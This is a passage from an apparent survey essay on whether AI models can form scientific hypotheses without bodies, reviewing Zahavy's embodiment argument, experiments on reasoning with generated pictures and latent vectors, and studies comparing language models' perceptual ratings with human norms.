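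Deduction starts from axioms, and the equivalence principle was one of Einstein's axioms. Zahavy concedes that a model could notice that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly across any distance, clashes with theories in which influences spread through fields. He also thinks that, given Einstein's assumptions, a model could plausibly derive the rest, and that it might have saved Einstein time. For example, in 1913 Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann found almost the right mathematical expression for gravity but dropped it because he mistakenly believed that it did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. The error took about two years to correct.

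Zahavy explains the jump with Magnani's idea of manipulative abduction, which means forming a hypothesis by handling something, physically or in the mind. A student does this when adding a line to a drawing of a triangle and seeing how a proof might go. On Zahavy's account, Einstein simulated the scene in the lift, including how it would feel, and then looked for an explanation of what he had imagined. The imagined feeling of acceleration matched his memory of the feeling of weight, so he concluded that the two were one phenomenon. The man woken by a thump did something similar when he compared imagined sounds with the one he remembered. Zahavy thinks that a language model can't do this because it works with the words of physics and has no access to falling bodies.

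He proposes world models rather than physical bodies. These programs generate a simulated environment and keep it physically consistent. He thinks ordinary video generators are not enough, since they may show an apple falling only because falling usually comes next in their training videos. He prefers systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie, in which an agent can act on the scene, so a later version might let the agent cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

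### Whether Einstein needed the image

Zahavy quotes Einstein's remark that language seemed to play no part in his thinking. It comes from a letter to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, in which Einstein added that the elements of his thought were visual and sometimes muscular, which supports Zahavy's account even more strongly. But the letter was published in 1945, almost 40 years after Einstein thought of the falling observer. The mathematician Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, cites the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people confidently give wrong causes for their own behaviour. Einstein's report is decent evidence that he had images, but weaker evidence that they led him to the idea. No report of one person's thinking could show that there was no other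 way to reach it.

The physics gives another reason to doubt this view. In a lift, a body can feel pressure under the feet and see things drop. Newton had already stated, in a corollary to his laws of motion, that bodies sharing the same acceleration move relative to one another as if it were absent. Einstein went further and supposed that the equivalence covers all of physics, including light and clocks. Nobody could have felt that, since the light beam in the lift bends by less than the width of a proton. Likewise, an agent in a world model learned from video could cut the cable and see the hammer float, but it would learn nothing about light. The image may have suggested the principle to Einstein, but he had to extend it well beyond anything he could imagine feeling, and the extension is easy to state in words.

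Physicists later derived the same equations without a falling observer. Balani and Panda report that Yong Zheng-Xin used this derivation as a counterexample in a blog reply to Zahavy in August 2026. *A Bottom-Up Derivation of Einstein's Field Equations in Harmonic Gauge* (2026) traces the approach to Robert Kraichnan and Suraj Gupta, and to later work by Richard Feynman, Steven Weinberg and Stanley Deser. The approach starts from special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory, and supposes that gravity is the effect of a massless particle with a property called spin 2. Only one simple theory describes such a particle's field. Energy has to be the source of the field, but the field carries energy, so it must also be a source of itself. That adds a term to the equations. The new term also carries energy, which adds another term, and so on without end. The sum of the series gives the equations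 of general relativity. Weinberg showed in 1964 that the equality of gravitational and inertial mass, which Einstein had used as a clue, also follows from this starting point.

The counterexample is limited because it rests on quantum theory that did not exist in 1907, and the physicists who developed the approach already knew the result they needed to derive. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) adds that the approach yields the dynamics of general relativity but does not by itself account for the geometry of spacetime. The counterexample shows that a reasoner given different axioms can reach Einstein's equations without imagining a fall, but someone still had to think of those axioms.

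Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck, who worked on the radiation inside a hot cavity. Classical physics gave every mode of vibration the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There are more and more modes at higher frequencies, so the total energy came out infinite. In 1900 Planck supposed that matter exchanges energy only in lumps of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. The average energy of a mode then becomes

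hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

Where hν is much smaller than kT, this is close to the classical value. Where hν is ten times kT, it is only 0.00045 kT, so high frequencies contribute almost nothing and the total is finite.

It is hard to see what bodily sensation could have suggested to Planck that energy comes in lumps. Balani and Panda write as if he was driven only by the infinite energy that classical physics predicted. But in October 1900 he found a formula that fitted new measurements of the spectrum of heat radiation, and some weeks later he introduced the lumps to derive it. Measurements therefore mattered more than Balani and Panda allow, but the example still counts against the need for a body.

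They also suggest that a system can invent a new axiom only if being wrong carries a physical penalty that grows with the error, as a prediction error uses up an animal's energy and attention. A language model uses the same amount of computation for a wrong answer as for a right one. They cite tests in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 100% on recalling established results about orbits and 17% on extrapolating far beyond them, while the uncertainty in its word predictions barely changed. This is evidence that the model can't detect when a question is beyond its abilities, but not that a physical penalty would help, which Balani and Panda have not tested. It is also unclear why the penalty has to be physical, since developers already run agents that check their own answers and keep working until a check passes.

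### From one discovery to every model

Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the jump, but one discovery can't establish that, even if Einstein did need his image. Zahavy would also have to show that new axioms in physics generally come from physical simulation, which Planck's example makes doubtful, and that nothing in a language model's vectors can do the job of a simulation. The question about vectors is empirical, and the evidence that text preserves coarse layouts but loses fine detail does not settle it.

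Some researchers have tried to test the claim by restricting what a model has read. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could reach general relativity. The date is a poor choice for testing the jump, because Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907. 张 describes an attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla, who trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it the elevator thought experiment and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's own explanation of that effect. Mostly it failed and repeated the phrasing of old physics books.

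Hla's result is weak evidence for Zahavy's view. Far less text survives from before 1900 than leading models train on, so the model may have failed more because it was weak than because it lacked a body. Later cutoffs allow more training text, but also more leaks of information from after the cutoff. Another team found that its model with a 1930 cutoff could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

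Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested one part of the jump: giving up the natural answer when the constraints exclude it. In their simplest puzzle, the solver has to say what a hidden set contains, and the natural answer is a single object. The set has at most three objects, and the puzzle adds an operation that moves at least one of them, leaves a particular one in place and restores everything when applied twice. The only solution is three objects, one of which stays in place while the other two swap.

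On a longer series of such puzzles, three commercial models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. So these models don't simply stick to the most natural pattern. But Shi and colleagues supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself that the equal fall of bodies was worth building a theory on.

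The question is also open in laboratory science. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still under debate, because experiments have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by AI systems such as Co-Scientist. A confirmed prediction is good evidence of useful abduction, though it need not involve a new axiom.

### What AI's mathematics bears on

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so the mathematical results that AI produced in 2026 do not directly refute it. In May an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, though many mathematicians criticised the announcement.

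They do bear on a broader claim in his conclusion, that the need for a jump "remains universal" and that in mathematics the simulation runs over "the abstract landscape of formal systems". If he is right, systems without a body can apparently make some jumps in mathematics. According to 张, Mullainathan called the Erdős result genuine conceptual progress because the AI introduced small new abstractions, although it built on ideas already in the literature. That is hard to reconcile with the view that current AI can only do induction and deduction. The result does not settle whether a new axiom about the physical world requires something more.

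Gangloff doubts that there is a single jump to make. He distinguishes several ways in which mathematicians come up with new concepts, and thinks that skill in one may not transfer to another. In August 2026, he observed that the headline results of AI systems were mostly constructions, such as a better arrangement of points or a faster way to multiply matrices. By contrast, the 19th-century mathematician Évariste Galois explained why some equations have no solution by formula by associating each equation with a group of permutations, a new kind of object that no number of examples would have produced. Mathematicians had also posed the Erdős and Navier–Stokes problems long before any AI worked on them, whereas nobody had asked Einstein to unify gravity with acceleration.

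The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that open research depends on belonging to a community that can invent new language for problems nobody foresaw. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he argues that scientists need such a community because they first have to agree on what counts as data and what is noise. He accepts that computers can make discoveries beyond human reach in a closed space, such as chess or clean data. But in open research, on his view, even a robot with excellent senses could fail as a scientist if it had no colleagues.

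### Farmer's reply

In *Abduction Without a Body*, Farmer (2026) accepts that a body can be sufficient for forming a scientific hypothesis but denies that it is always necessary. He argues that a reasoner needs a representation that makes the relevant structure easy to get at, which physical experience or a diagram can supply. For example, a contour map may hold the same information as a long table of heights, but someone looking at the map can see the ridge. Farmer calls this representational grounding, to distinguish it from Harnad's question of what a symbol refers to.

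He adds that scientific drawing conventions tend to preserve mathematical structure, because drawings that get it wrong mislead the people who use them. Physicists draw a spin-2 field as short lines without arrowheads, because both the line and the field look the same after half a turn. Two research areas may therefore draw the same structure even when they share no vocabulary that would help people find the connection.

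Farmer's counterexample is a session on 10 July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a multimodal model from Anthropic. He showed it a figure from a mathematical model of gravitational-wave memory, the lasting displacement that a gravitational wave leaves behind. He asked it to search the web for similar-looking images and examine their sources for ways to improve the mathematical model. Claude replied that one panel followed the drawing style of weak-lensing maps, which show how the gravity of unseen matter slightly stretches the images of distant galaxies. It then proposed that the two fields use the same mathematics. In both, one operation turns a quantity spread over a sphere into a pattern of short lines, and another reverses this.

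Farmer checked the proposal, and it held up. Any pattern on a sphere is a sum of components, numbered ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on from coarse to fine. In both fields, the full operation multiplies each component by (ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2), apart from a constant factor. This product is 24 for ℓ = 2 and 120 for ℓ = 3, but zero for ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, so both methods lose the two coarsest components.

A single genuine case is enough to refute the claim that models can never do this, but it doesn't show how often a model would succeed, and Farmer himself lists several weaknesses in this case. The session was part of a longer project with the same model, so he can't rule out every way the answer might have leaked in. He also suggested looking for lookalikes, and the checks took place in the same workflow that had produced the idea. Most important here, the figure contained labels and equations, so the model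 may have made the connection from the text, with little help from the drawing.

Zahavy could also reply that the episode is not a jump in his sense, because both pieces of mathematics already existed and the model only had to recognise that they matched. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may also be a match of this kind, since it equates two things that physicists had kept apart. But Einstein had to work out what followed if the match held for all of physics, whereas weak-lensing researchers had already done the corresponding work in Claude's case.

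Farmer also argues against a stronger view than Zahavy's, namely that a reasoner needs continuous physical interaction with the world. Zahavy requires only a simulator. A fair reading of the episode is that a model with image input but no body can sometimes use a labelled figure to form a hypothesis that connects different fields, when a person tells it where to look.

To test whether the method is reliable, Farmer has designed a benchmark of 30 scientific figures called DAB-30. Some of the figures have a documented counterpart in another field, which the system has to find. Others are decoys that keep the look of a figure but break its structure, for example by putting a single arrowhead on each line of a spin-2 field. For the rest, nobody knows whether a counterpart exists. The system has to test its own proposals and may decline to make one, and a false discovery is penalized more heavily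 than a miss.

The design also includes a version without the text, one with only the equations and one with only prose. If a system does as well with the equations alone as with the full figure, it did not need the drawing to find the structure. Farmer had published no results as of August 2026.

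## The view that training on other media supplies what is missing

Zahavy would give a model a simulator to act on, but many other researchers start with something simpler, a picture that the model makes and then uses as it reasons. They think models fall short on spatial problems because of their training data and because they have to put every intermediate step into words. Developers could fix both problems without giving the model a body. *Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a jigsaw. A person imagines two pieces side by side and sees whether the edges meet, but a model that can only output text has to describe the edges. If this view is right, models should get better at spatial problems when they can produce pictures, or vectors that stand in for them, and use them in their next steps.

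The most direct way to test whether a model reasons with the pictures it produces is to corrupt or remove a picture and see whether the answer changes. A higher benchmark score is not enough, because new systems usually come with extra training that might have produced the same gain without pictures, and a longer chain of words might have matched it. A model can also produce a picture that has no effect on its answer.

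### Four ways through a maze

Suppose a model has to find a route through this maze from S to G without entering a square marked #.

```
S . #
# . .
. # G
```

The answer is right, down, right, down. A model that reasons in ordinary sentences must track its position with statements such as "now in the middle square of the top row", and a mistake in one statement carries over into the next.

A model can instead draw with text characters, typing the maze again after each move and marking where it has been. After two moves the drawing is:

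```
S x #
# x .
. # G
```

The next step can then rely on an up-to-date map. The model reads back only characters, in the order it typed them. The square below its current position is a fixed number of characters further on, so even a text-only model can use this method.

If the maze is a photograph, the model can edit it with tools by writing a short program that, for example, enlarges one corner or draws a red line between two squares. The software runs the program, and the edited photograph goes through the image encoder, as the original did. The edit is accurate unless the program contains wrong coordinates, but these tools can't show anything that was not in the photograph.

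A model can send an image generator an instruction, such as "draw this maze from directly above with the route in red", and get back a new picture, which also passes through the encoder. The generator may move a wall, and nothing in the resulting vectors marks that wall as a mistake.

In latent visual reasoning, the model uses its final vector as its next input instead of turning it into a word or drawing an image. It does this for a few steps, usually between four and twelve, and then returns to text. Developers train the model to make these vectors resemble the ones an encoder would produce from a helpful picture, such as the maze with the route drawn in. Because the vectors never become words or images, nobody can check the route by looking at them.

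### Typed pictures

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Mind's Eye of LLMs*, tested the typed method on GPT-4 with the single instruction "Visualize the state after each reasoning step." On 496 maps, GPT-4 found the complete route 14.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% when told to think step by step. It chose the right next move in 55% of cases, compared with 49%. In a tiling puzzle that required choosing between two orientations of a piece, its score rose from 54% to 64%. GPT-4 Vision, which received the maps as images, found the complete route in only 5.7% of cases.

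GPT-4's drawings were often wrong. In the tiling puzzle, only 24% of its final drawings were accurate, and it answered 77% of those cases correctly. By those figures, it was also right in about 60% of the other cases, on a question with two options. An accurate drawing seems to help, but the puzzles GPT-4 drew accurately may have been easier. The comparison also does not control for the extra text that drawing adds.

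Drawing helped little when arithmetic could solve the task. When the landmarks lay on a ring of 12, GPT-4 could turn "15 steps clockwise, then 3 back" into (15 − 3) mod 12 = 0, which is the starting point. It scored 52.5% on this task with step-by-step reasoning and 49.5% with drawing. Drawing also did not reliably help weaker models, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

### Edited and generated pictures

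*Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) builds on Wu and colleagues' *Visualization-of-Thought* method with a model that generates an actual image of each state as it reasons. Yang and colleagues retrained that system on 1,000 examples, and it solved 11% of their maze-planning problems. Another model they trained only on the correct answers, with no pictures or written reasoning, solved 72%. The original developers had used nearly seven times as many examples, so the retrained version may understate what the method can do.

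The strongest results of 2026 for generated images come from Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues in *Reasoning with Image Generation*. Their system, ReImagin, needs no new training. A multimodal model reasons in text and can request a picture from a separate image generator at any point by writing an instruction. They compared ReImagin with the same model answering directly and with Visual Sketchpad, an earlier system whose fixed tools crop images, find objects and estimate depth. They also ran ReImagin with the generator disabled, so that each request returned the original image unchanged.

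These are the results with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except for hidden objects, where the figure is an error and lower is better.

| Task | No tools | Fixed tools | ReImagin | ReImagin, generator disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing dashed lines | 70.7 | 75.7 | 91.0 | 77.5 |
| Predicting collisions | 60.3 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 65.0 |
| Relating two views of a room | 49.0 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 54.5 |
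| Finding the missing piece | 37.2 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 36.5 |
| Judging depth | 91.7 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 92.7 |
| Counting hidden objects (error) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 |

The line-tracing result is convincing. Each picture shows four numbers and four letters joined by dashed lines, some of which pass close to one another. ReImagin uses the generator to make the lines solid, which makes them much easier to follow. Disabling the generator lowered the score by 13.5 points. Longer reasoning in words doesn't explain the gain, because ReImagin wrote about 350 tokens of text per question, compared with 600 for the model without tools.

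The pictures contributed less on other tasks. About half of the gain on collisions and on the two views of a room remained without the generator, so that half must have come from other parts of the system, such as its instructions and its ability to run code. The room task also required the generator to draw ten candidate floor plans, from which Gemini picked the one that best followed the instruction. With a single floor plan, ReImagin scored 53.3%, slightly below the version with no generator. The missing-piece test had only 26 puzzles, too few to support a strong conclusion.

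Singhi and colleagues also gave the rival methods more computation on the room task by taking a majority vote over 20 answers. With Gemini, the fixed tools then scored 57.3%, close to ReImagin's 59.0%. With Qwen 3.5, a smaller open model, they scored 48.7%, about the same as ReImagin's 48.0%. A clear gap remained only with GPT-5, where the fixed tools scored 36.7% and ReImagin scored 43.7%.

Counting hidden objects is the task closest to Thagard's imagined grocery cart. A black square covers part of a regular arrangement of objects, and the generator removes the square and fills in what was probably behind it. The new picture is thus a pictorial hypothesis. An answer of 10 when the true count is 12 gives an error of 100 × 2/22, or about 9. Gemini's average error fell from 8.9 to 7.1, but it was already 7.7 with the generator disabled, and the difference between 7.7 and 7.1 is within the margin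 of error. It is therefore unclear whether Gemini needed the picture to form a hypothesis.

Singhi and colleagues checked 120 of the pictures by hand and found that about 75% showed what the model had asked for. The final answer was correct in 87% of cases with a faithful picture and 43% with an unfaithful one. They acknowledge that harder problems may produce both bad pictures and bad answers. But choosing the best of ten floor plans raised Gemini's score by nearly six points with nothing else changed, which is better evidence that a picture's content matters.

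People had also told the model which picture to make, through worked examples for each task. Without these examples, Gemini with the generator did about as well as Gemini with no tools on most tasks, and worse on counting, where its error was 12.1. An automatic search recovered much of the loss by running the system on questions with known answers, having Gemini propose better instructions, and repeating this for four rounds, at a cost of about $214 per task. Line tracing reached 87.3%. The need for such help is an important limit for abduction, because someone explaining a scratch must work out what to picture before the picture can help.

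### Longer chains of pictures

ReImagin made an average of 1.2 pictures per question. *MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) studied problems that need several changes in a row. One is predicting where the holes will be when someone unfolds a punched sheet of paper. Another, Rush Hour, asks the player to free a red car from a car park by moving the vehicles that block it. The puzzles have five levels, based on the number of steps the solution needs.

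Drawing pictures between steps did not consistently help the models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often did better than its image-generating version, and by the fifth level every model was at or below chance. On Rush Hour, models generally fell far behind the human comparison group, though that group was only five doctoral students, two of whom were among the researchers. Scores rose when Zeller and colleagues supplied correct pictures of the steps, so mistakes in the generated pictures were part of the problem, but on most tasks the models still could not use correct pictures well. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 matched the human group on Rush Hour when given a text list of every vehicle's position, size and direction. This suggests they could plan the moves but had trouble getting the layout from the image.

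The two sets of results are more compatible than they seem, even though ReImagin used the same Gemini image model that struggled here. ReImagin mostly needed one good picture, which is easier to get than several in a row. If 75% of pictures are faithful and errors are independent, the chance of five faithful pictures in a row is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. ReImagin also left the reasoning to a separate model with instructions on what to draw. Generated pictures can even hurt performance. In *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025), they lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 on an imagery test. These were models from 2025, and better generators should at least reduce the errors that build up from step to step.

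Developers also train models on examples in which text and pictures alternate. In the method that *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) describes for producing such examples, a writing model receives the question, the correct answer and a set of finished pictures, then writes the text between the pictures as if it had generated them itself. The result looks like reasoning with pictures, but the writing model had the answer from the start. A model trained on these examples might therefore learn to describe pictures without learning to depend on them.

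Some newer training methods reward a model for the pictures it makes while reasoning, as well as for its answer. In *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026), a model plans a drawing, makes it, inspects the result and continues, while an automatic checker compares each drawing with a correct one. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (2026) includes a rubric for scoring each picture from 1 to 10 on criteria such as whether it adds new, correct information and whether it could mislead. These scores should discourage useless pictures, but a model can still answer without using a picture that scores well.

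### Vectors in place of pictures

Yang and colleagues built Mirage, one of the first systems for latent visual reasoning, on a multimodal Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. For each training problem they made a helper image, such as a maze with the solution marked in red arrows. The image encoder converted it into many vectors, which they averaged down to four. They first trained the model to produce vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as these four. Then they trained it only on its text, so that the vectors could change in whatever way helped the answer. In some versions they added reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers.

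Before training, the model solved 6% of the maze-planning problems. Training it only on the correct answers, with no latent vectors, raised that to 72%. Mirage reached 76% when it answered without written reasoning, so training on answers accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The vectors made a larger difference among versions that wrote out their reasoning, raising the score from 47% to 58%, but this was still below the 72% from answers alone. On a jigsaw test, Mirage scored 88%, against 87% for training on answers.

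Yang and colleagues also gave the helper images to models as input, and accuracy came close to 100% after training. They took this as a sign of how much Mirage could gain if its vectors captured everything in the images. For maze planning, though, the helper image shows the correct route in arrows, so a high score shows only that the model can follow them.

Several teams then tested whether the vectors affected the answer. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced all the latent vectors in Monet, a later system of this kind, with a single vector that was the same for every question. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two others. Replacing Mirage's vectors with random noise also made almost no difference. When the team asked 30 questions about image details that Monet's vectors should have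 captured, a model that received only the vectors did worse than one guessing from the text of the question.

In the comparison most relevant to this view, Li and colleagues replaced each picture between the reasoning steps in Monet's training data with a written description of what it showed, such as an enlarged detail. A model trained on this version reasoned only in words, yet it beat Monet, which reasons with latent vectors, by 4.0 points on a test with very high-resolution images and by 4.9 on another with real-world scenes.

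In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four systems, including Monet, by replacing the vectors with zeros, noise or vectors from an unrelated image, or by skipping them altogether. For every system and benchmark, at least one of these changes left accuracy within two percentage points of normal. Even the correct vectors, computed from the helper images, barely improved the answers. Viveiros and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which most of the helper images were crops of the original. A crop adds no information for a model that already has the whole image, so the model can learn to answer without using the vectors.

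To check this, they covered up the relevant part of each photograph, so that only the vectors carried the information. A model trained this way scored 75% with the correct vectors and 59% with noise. A control model trained with meaningless filler tokens in place of the vectors, which give the same number of computing steps but no picture, also scored 59%. On the ordinary photographs, the filler had done as well as the correct vectors, with 79% each.

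Their most informative test used shapes like those in the game Tetris. The model sees shape A and a rotated copy, B, and must choose which of four options shows a third shape, C, rotated the same way. The helper image demonstrates the rotation. With the correct vectors, a specially trained model got 86% right. With the vectors it produced, it got 33%, about the same as the filler control at 34% and not much above the 25% expected from guessing. The vectors it produced were almost identical from one puzzle to the next. So the model could use a correct representation of the rotation but had not learned to produce one, which it would need to do to imagine a hypothesis.

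Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, confirmed the problem in another set of four systems, including Mirage and Monet. They deleted the vectors, swapped them with those from another question or shuffled them, then did the same to the written reasoning. Damaging the text usually lowered the probability of the model's original answer far more than damaging the vectors did. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards correct text whether or not the vectors contributed to it.

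Their remedy, AnchorSim, changes the training objective. The model makes each prediction twice, once with its vectors visible and once with them hidden, and is penalised when the two predictions agree. A second copy of the model, which has the correct answer, supplies examples of good reasoning so that the model doesn't just learn to make the two predictions differ. When Luo and colleagues corrupted the vectors and let the model finish its reasoning, 29% to 37% of its answers changed, and accuracy fell by up to 9 points from 60%. Without AnchorSim, 15% to 17% changed and accuracy did not fall. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the vectors help the model than the changed answers are, because the new objective directly rewards sensitivity to the vectors, whether or not it is useful.

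The average score over nine benchmarks rose from 48.9% for the original model to 62.4%. Ordinary training on mixed text and vectors had already raised it to 59.7%, with much of that gain coming from one maze benchmark that the training data covered. AnchorSim, which makes the vectors affect the answer, added the other 2.7 points. This is the best evidence so far for latent images, but the gain is small, and the vectors may not resemble images at all. Luo and colleagues require only that the vectors carry information from the picture that bears on the answer, which a compact description could also do.

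### Simulators

The main advantage of a simulator over a picture is that it enforces fixed rules. A maze program would block a move through a wall, while a generated picture can show a route that passes through one. Wu and colleagues mention a 2022 system by Ruibo Liu and colleagues in which an external simulation predicts the result of an experiment and a language model reasons from that result. The model can receive the result as text, so this kind of help does not depend on images. But somebody has to write the rules first, so a program built on Newton's laws, for instance, would offer no new explanation of why a hammer and an apple fall at the same rate.

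Video generators learn from footage, so in principle they could supply regularities that nobody has written down. Zeller and colleagues gave Google's Veo 3.1 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6 the first frame of a Rush Hour puzzle and had them generate the rest as a video. Neither model beat chance at any level, even though the scoring program that read the moves from the video ignored small visual faults. This result supports Zahavy's preference for world models over ordinary video generators, though Rush Hour tests planning as well as knowledge of how objects move.

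All these experiments concern vision, although the same loop could in principle work with sound. None of the systems described here generates candidate sounds and compares them with a recording, which a machine would have to do to explain the thump in the night.

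## How much of the structure of perception text-trained models recover

If text contains the information people get from perception, a model trained mainly on text should judge how similar sensations are much as people do. Marjieh and colleagues, who found that GPT models reproduced the colour wheel, tested this for pitch, loudness, colour, spoken consonants, taste and timbre (the quality that distinguishes an oboe from a flute playing the same note). The models received only text. Each prompt explained the rating task, gave three pairs with people's ratings as examples, and named a new pair, such as two colours identified by their web codes. Each model rated every pair ten times, and the researchers correlated the averages with human data. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of figures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

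| Sensation | Stimuli | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | .92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | .89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | .89 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | .57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | .54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | .42 |

The three highest figures are for sensations that people can specify with numbers. If a prompt gives two tones as 71.1 and 71.6 decibels, a model can get close to the right answer by subtracting, whether or not it has learned anything about how loudness seems to a listener. Words such as "oboe" and "quinine" contain no such quantity, so a model has to rely on what people have written about the sensations, and its judgments agree only moderately with people's.

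Notes further apart generally sound less alike, but Western listeners hear two notes exactly an octave apart as unusually similar. The models' ratings also jumped at the octave, which subtraction doesn't explain. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its pitch ratings, it mentioned octaves and frequency ratios, which introductions to music theory cover.

In another test, Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the codes of 330 colours and asked it to choose a name for each from a list. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (siniy) and light blue (goluboy), and GPT-4 used both when the prompt was in Russian. It therefore categorised the same colours differently in different languages, as people do. But in English, GPT-4 called 46 of the colours turquoise, while people chose that name for only 15.

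Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how strongly each of 71 colours goes with each of 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". Its ratings correlated with people's at .67 on average, ranging from .08 to .93 for single concepts. The ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at .93 on average, so GPT-4 could have matched people's ratings much more closely.

### How high a score can go

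Four of the six human datasets in Marjieh and colleagues' study came from earlier publications, which may have been in the models' training data. The other two, for pitch and consonants, were collected too recently to be included. The pitch result is therefore good evidence that a model can work out similarities without having been trained on a table of them.

They also used the new data to measure how well people agree with one another. They split the raters in two and correlated the two halves' ratings, which gave .90 for pitch and .46 for consonants. GPT-4 scored .92 and .57, and they concluded that it was on a par with people.

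That comparison flatters the model. Each half's average contains noise from individual raters, so two halves agree with each other less than either agrees with the average of a very large group. If the halves correlate at r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the whole group's average as

R = 2r / (1 + r),

and a flawless predictor would correlate with that average at √R. For consonants, R = 0.92 / 1.46 = .63 and √R = .79. GPT-4 was better than half of the raters at predicting the answers, but it was still some way from the .79 that the data allow. (If the published .46 already includes this correction, the limit is √.46, or .68.) For pitch the limit is .97, and GPT-4 nearly reached it.

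A correlation also doesn't reflect the overall level of the ratings, so a model that doubled every human rating would still have a correlation of 1. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) found that models generally rate words as involving more senses, and more strongly, than people do. On a scale from 0 to 5, for example, people gave "teatime" 2.7 for taste and 1.3 for touch, while GPT-4o gave it 4.4 and 2.9.

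One model's score does not represent all models. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) collected about 75 million word ratings from ten open models on 14 scales, and the models' average correlations with people ranged from .48 to .67. Individual models' quirks about particular words accounted for 14% of the variation in sensory ratings but only 5% in ratings of pleasantness, so the models agreed with one another more about whether a thing is good or bad than about how people sense it.

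### Words rated for senses and movements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested which kinds of human word ratings language models can match. They used two published sets of average ratings, known as norms. In the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as pleasantness, size and how easy the word is to picture. In the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including interoception (the sense of the body's inner state), and through actions of five parts of the body. About 4,442 words appear in both sets.

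Xu and colleagues gave the words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The models first replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked instead how far "human beings" experience each thing. The ratings are therefore reports about others' experience, like those of Marmor's blind students on colour.

They then tested whether each model agreed with individual raters less than the raters agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

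| Model | Non-sensory scales | Senses | Body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models' agreement with raters falls from non-sensory to sensory to motor scales. The table shows this fall, but GPT-4 did far better than the paper's title suggests. It matched individual raters on most of the senses, and on vision and touch it agreed with them more than they agreed with one another. But a model that had learned only the average opinion would also agree with raters more than most individuals do.

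The three-step pattern also differs between companies. When the researchers compared the models' similarity structures with people's, the OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the non-sensory scales (a gap of 0.13 standard deviations) but much worse on the body parts (1.87). The Google models did far worse on both the senses and the body parts, with no credible difference between the two.

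Xu and colleagues suggest that the models' motor scores are low because people write less about how they move than about what they sense, or because motor knowledge depends more on having a body. The test itself may also have lowered the scores, since the human raters saw a drawing of the five body parts while the models read a description. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) left out the motor ratings for that reason, but this difference probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

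Text-trained models do surprisingly well on interoception. Lee and colleagues had GPT models rate 3,611 of the Lancaster words. The models' interoception ratings correlated with people's at .55 for GPT-3.5, .66 for GPT-4 and .73 for GPT-4o, compared with .71 between two groups of ten human raters. By the formula above, the limit is about .91, so GPT-4o was as good as ten raters but well short of the limit. GPT-4o has no body, but people often write about hunger, breath and pain.

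### Pictures or size

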